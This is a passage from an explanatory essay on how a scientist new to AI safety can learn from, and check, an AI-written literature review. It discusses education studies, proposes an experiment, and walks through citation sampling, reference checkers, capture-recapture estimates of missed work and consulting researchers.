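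Results from research on education are more favourable. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 studies in which 955 students studied either with a personalised learning aid based on a language model or in another way. The AI group scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

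These results don't necessarily contradict Melumad and Yun's, because a learning aid, unlike a summary, can ask questions and adapt to the student. The neuroscientist might therefore learn more by having a chatbot quiz her about a review than by only reading it.

### What carries over to a scientist changing fields

Yun explained the results to New Mexico State University this way: people using ordinary search have to compare and combine sources, while an AI summary does this for them. The same could happen to a trained scientist. If the neuroscientist reads in a report that two papers have conflicting findings on sparse autoencoders, she has less reason to read both and work out why.

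But she also skips this work when she reads a survey by human experts, and few people would advise a newcomer to avoid surveys. The experiments compared AI summaries with web search, so they can't show whether an AI-written review teaches less than a human-written one.

Ordinary search may also work less well in an unfamiliar technical field than for gardening. Someone who wants to grow vegetables already knows what to type, but the neuroscientist may not know the term "sparse autoencoder" and might spend her first day on papers she can't follow. A review could give her enough vocabulary to search well.

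She would also read differently from the participants, who were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. She has years of practice reading papers, and her career depends on choosing a good project. Some of Melumad and Yun's later experiments used topics that mattered personally to the participants and found the same pattern, so motivation alone may not prevent shallow learning. None of the experiments tested whether research training prevents it.

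*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) describes a study closer to her situation. Its participants used a social science search engine, once on a topic they knew, such as their main research area, and once on an assigned topic. They had an AI summary for only one of these searches. The summary drew on only the titles, abstracts and keywords of the top five results, so it was much narrower than a literature review.

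### The missing experiment

A direct test would recruit scientists from other fields who want to enter AI safety but have never worked in it. Training programmes could invite their applicants to take part. The organisers would assign each person either interpretability or AI control, then randomly choose one of three starting points:

- a new report from a deep-research tool
- a recent survey by human specialists
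- a search engine with AI answers turned off

Everyone would have 20 hours over two weeks to learn the topic. After the first two hours, they could read any paper or forum post but not ask an AI system for another overview. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) shows one way to enforce such a rule. Participants in its Google group added "-ai" to every search to hide the AI summaries, and the researchers checked screenshots.

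Each person in the AI group should receive a separately generated report, because repeated runs can produce very different reference lists. If everyone read the same report, the experiment might only test one unusually good or bad report.

Specialists who hadn't seen any of the reviews would write the knowledge test, to avoid the advantage SurveyBench gave to human surveys. Participants would take versions of the test before they started, after two weeks and after three months. They would define terms, explain both sides of a dispute and find the flaw in a short paper. They would also rate their confidence in each answer, since Zhang and colleagues warn that fluent text may lead readers to trust a survey too much.

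To measure research ability, each participant would write a two-page project proposal after three months. Specialists would grade the proposals without knowing what each participant had started with. They would check whether the project was feasible, whether someone had already done it, and whether the participant knew the main objections. They could also ask each participant to name another approach to the problem, to test for framing lock-in. After a year, the organisers would find out which projects participants had pursued or abandoned, and why.

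The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 / d²,

where d is the smallest difference between two groups worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.5, each group needs 64 people. If a fifth drop out, the organisers would have to recruit 80 per group, or 240 in total. To detect a difference of 0.3, they would need about 178 per group before allowing for dropouts.

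Few programmes could supply that many people alone, so several would probably have to run the experiment together. They should pay participants to return for the later tests, because uneven dropout, as in *Althea*, could make one starting point look better than it is. By the time the one-year results arrived, newer tools would probably have replaced the ones tested, but the organisers could repeat the two-week test with each new generation.

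## How can a newcomer check and correct such a review?

A newcomer can check an AI-written review in a day or a little longer by opening a random sample of its citations, running two searches of her own to see what it missed, and looking for other ways to divide the subject. Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. Polk Research Intelligence's *AI Found the Sources. Did It Find the Literature?*, a guide from a university library in Wisconsin, similarly distinguishes between checking the sources, the search and the balance of the whole collection.

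It helps to decide first what the review is for, because that determines how much to check. *How to not do a literature review* is a guide by a former aspiring neuroscientist who filled a spreadsheet with 50 papers before remembering that the goal was to write a project proposal. The writer then drafted the proposal from memory and saw which questions to answer by reading.

Suppose the neuroscientist wants to build a probe that detects deception in language models. She has an AI-written review of interpretability that cites 40 sources in support of 120 claims.

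### Open a random sample of citations

She numbers the 120 claims and uses a spreadsheet to pick 20 at random. If she picked them herself, she might choose the ones that look doubtful and learn little about the rest. She samples claims instead of sources because a source may support one claim and not another. She also checks every claim her project depends on, but counts those separately.

For each claim, she takes four steps:

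1. She compares the title, authors and venue with those on the source itself. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, found errors in all of these.
2. She looks for the passage that supports the claim. If she can't find one, the citation fails.
3. She compares the strength of the two statements. A result from one small model doesn't support a claim about language models in general.
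4. She reads the limitations section. *Literature Review with AI*, a University of Michigan guide, warns that AI summaries tend to keep a paper's main finding and drop the conditions attached to it.

Suppose all 20 citations pass. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest error rate that still gives a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If a newcomer checks 20 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the review's error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. In a review with 120 claims, around 15 could be wrong. A quick approximation of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks, which gives 15% for 20 checks and 5% for 60.

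If the newcomer finds three errors in 20 checked claims, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Correcting those three isn't enough, because at the same rate 15 of the 100 unchecked claims would also be wrong. She should look for something the errors have in common, such as the section or the kind of overstatement, and check similar claims next.

Three errors in 20 citations wouldn't show that the review is worse than human work. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of how accurately medical publications represent their sources. They found errors in 16.9% of cases, or about 3.4 in every 20, and serious errors in 8.0%. Rates varied widely between studies, and AI safety papers may be more or less accurate.

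Opening the sources seems to affect readers' trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked an answer's random citations trusted it no more than an answer with no citations. But people may also check more often when they already distrust an answer.

The neuroscientist's own judgement can be wrong too. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from deep-research reports in their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims, most of which contained planted errors. Their task was harder than hers because they had to compare each claim with the wider literature, not only with the cited source.

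The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three AI agents in turn, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Part of the gain might have come from seeing the same claims several times. When a specialist and an agent were both wrong, the specialist never corrected the mistake. The neuroscientist could therefore ask an AI agent to find the relevant passage, then read it herself. She should also take breaks, because Huang and colleagues noticed in a pilot that attention faded over long sessions.

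### Use automatic checkers to narrow the work

Software can check whether all 40 sources exist. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such checkers in July 2026 on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or works they couldn't trace.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
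|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problem references but flagged half of the good ones. If two of the neuroscientist's 40 sources had problems, it would probably flag both and about 19 good ones. She would still save time, because she could accept the other 19 and look up only the flagged ones. The results might differ on other documents, since 26 of the problem references came from one of the three documents tested.

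Many of the citation checkers' false alarms came from software misreading PDFs or from gaps in databases. The checkers rely mostly on scholarly databases, so they may well flag a real Alignment Forum post as fake. They also don't test whether a source supports the claim, and citing sources that don't is the more common fault in recent tools.

Huang and colleagues built an agent that checks each claim by searching for evidence and reading the documents it finds. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83% of the claims in their benchmark correctly and cost $1.16 per claim, or about $140 for the neuroscientist's review. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim and the accuracy to 76%. Both accuracy figures may be too high, because the specialists used this agent's evidence when they revised the benchmark's answers.

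### Search twice to estimate what is missing

Checking coverage takes longer because nothing in the review shows that a work is missing. Interpretability is too large a field to check this way, so the neuroscientist limits the check to probes that detect deception. To keep her standard the same between searches, she decides in advance that a work counts if it tests such a probe on a language model or criticises such a test.

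Next, she lists about ten relevant works from human-written surveys, to test whether her search terms find them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, ran this kind of test with 32 known studies, which the reviewers chose before they looked at any results. Their first search found only 22. Some of the missing studies described "repairing" or "optimizing" code and never used the phrase "code generation". With more search terms, the reviewers found 30.

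The second figure is inflated because some of the new terms came from the missed studies. A separate check of 21 conferences and journals suggested that the search had found about 77% of the relevant papers there.

The neuroscientist then runs two searches without using the results of one to guide the other. The first covers a scholarly index. The second covers forums, laboratory websites and the papers that their posts link to, because scholarly indexes leave out much of this work. If a forum post and a paper report the same research, she counts them as one work.

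Suppose the first search finds 60 works and the second finds 50, with 30 in both. The first search found 30 of the 50 works in the second, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant works, then its 60 works are 60% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of works the two searches found, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. Together, the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different works, so about 20 are probably still missing.

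Ecologists developed this method to count wild animals. They caught, marked and released some, then saw how many marked animals turned up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied it to medical trials in one journal. They compared a database search with a hand search and estimated that together the searches had missed only two of 160 trials. They had no complete list of trials to check this estimate against.

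Spoor and colleagues also give a version for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 31 − 1 ≈ 99.

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84 to 115, so the two searches may have missed from 4 to 35 works. This range is valid only if finding a work in one search doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other.

The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same works. Suppose there are 100 works, 50 famous and 50 obscure, and each search finds 90% of the famous ones but only 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 50 works, and on average they share about 41, nearly all of them famous. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61, which is 39 too low. The estimate is also too low if both searches use the word "deception" and miss papers that say "dishonesty".

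The estimate can be too high if the two searches cover different places. If one search returned only journal papers and the other only forum posts, they might share just five works published in both places. The formula would then give 60 × 50 / 5 = 600, even if the two searches had found almost everything. Collecting the papers that posts link to reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Both biases could affect the neuroscientist's searches, and she can't tell which is larger.

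The list of missing works is therefore more useful to her than the estimate. If the review cites only 25 of the 80 works she found, she can go through the other 55 and add the ones that matter for her project. She could also ask the tool to revise the review using those works, but she would then have to check the new claims.

A quicker test is to compare the review with the reference lists of human-written surveys. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested its own search this way and found that it had captured 95% of 83 relevant papers cited in the two closest surveys. According to the paper, this doesn't measure coverage of the whole literature. A work that both surveys missed wouldn't count against the search.

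### Look for another framing

The neuroscientist first tests the framing by asking her question again in another field's vocabulary. She might replace "interpretability" with "explainable AI" or "transparency", and "probe" with "decoder", the word she would use when working with brain recordings. She should do this in a new conversation so that the first report doesn't influence the second. Even the field's central terms vary. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety notes that some academics say "steerability" instead of "alignment".

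Finding the right search term can take several attempts. *Literature review for academic outsiders*, a guide for people who have never been to university, describes a search for why some people find satisfaction in terrible conditions. A search for soldiers' attitudes to war led to a book with a chapter on morale. Studies of spies and undercover police didn't quite fit, but a search for "missionary morale" found a 1920 book on exactly that subject. The guide recommends asking other people when a searcher doesn't know what a literature is called.

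Second, she asks for the strongest critics of each approach in the review, with links to their own words. A general request for "criticisms of interpretability" might return only objections to reverse engineering. She then reads the critics herself, because models tend to soften criticism and don't always use opposing evidence well, as Xiao and Yu found. She can also look for criticism in later papers that cite a method's main paper.

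Third, she compares the review's section headings with a map of the field made by people. Suppose her review has sections on circuits, sparse autoencoders and probes. The interpretability page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also has sections on data attribution (12 papers) and on how networks develop during training (14 papers). Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data, could matter for her project because it might show where a model learned to deceive.

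A missing heading isn't necessarily a mistake, since people divide the subject in different ways too. A second map would help her see which divisions are widely shared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) is more recent, but it surveys only mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, so she should pair it with a source that also covers other approaches.

### Ask a working researcher

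Some questions are quicker to answer by asking a researcher than by searching. Someone who works on deception probes may know at once which test sets people no longer trust, or which idea three groups have tried and abandoned without publishing. A search for those unpublished attempts could take days and find nothing.

The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Greenhalgh and Peacock, in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, traced how they had found the 495 sources in a review of how health services adopt new practices. They already knew of 23% of the sources or learned of them by emailing colleagues, which "took little time". Database searches took 40 minutes of work per useful paper, while looking up later papers that cited a key paper took 15 minutes.

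A newcomer would gain less from this method, because she has fewer contacts and knows less of the literature. The study also dates from 2005, long before AI search. But it suggests she should ask people early, not only after every search has failed.

A newcomer can find people to ask in the review's own sources or on a map of the field. The *Shallow Review* lists ten names under pragmatic interpretability, although some, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, are unlikely to answer a stranger's email. *How to not do a literature review* recommends at least looking at a researcher's papers before contacting them. Its author spoke to scientists in Louisiana, Greece and Australia and learned which parts of their projects had been hard and which existed only because a reviewer had asked for them.

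The neuroscientist should ask at least two researchers who favour different approaches about the review, because a single researcher could pass on a framing as easily as an AI tool does. She shouldn't ask them to check the citations, because she can do that herself.

### How long it takes, and which steps have evidence

The times below are rough estimates for someone who can already read scientific papers but is new to AI safety.

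| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open 20 random citations and the most important others | 2–3 hours | The sampling arithmetic is standard, but readers can misjudge claims. |
| Run a reference checker and look up what it flags | 30 minutes | Tested on 104 references. |
| Run two searches and compare them | 3–4 hours | Used in medical reviews, but apparently untested in AI safety. |
| Ask again in another vocabulary | 1 hour | More search terms improved coverage in a software review. The effect on framing is untested. |
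| Ask for critics and read them | 1 hour | Requests for opposing evidence had mixed results in experiments on AI agents. |
| Compare the headings with a human-made map | 30 minutes | Sensible but untested. |
| Contact two researchers | 1 hour | Asking colleagues worked well in one medical review. |

The total is 9 to 11 hours, not counting time spent waiting for replies or reading papers in full. *How to not do a literature review* describes taking a whole day to understand a single paper.

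That much effort is reasonable before a project that will take months, but too much for someone who only wants to know what interpretability is. She could instead check the five claims that surprised her most, compare the headings with a map of the field and email one researcher, in about two hours. Five checks are too few to estimate an error rate, so she should still open the source before she repeats any other claim from the review.
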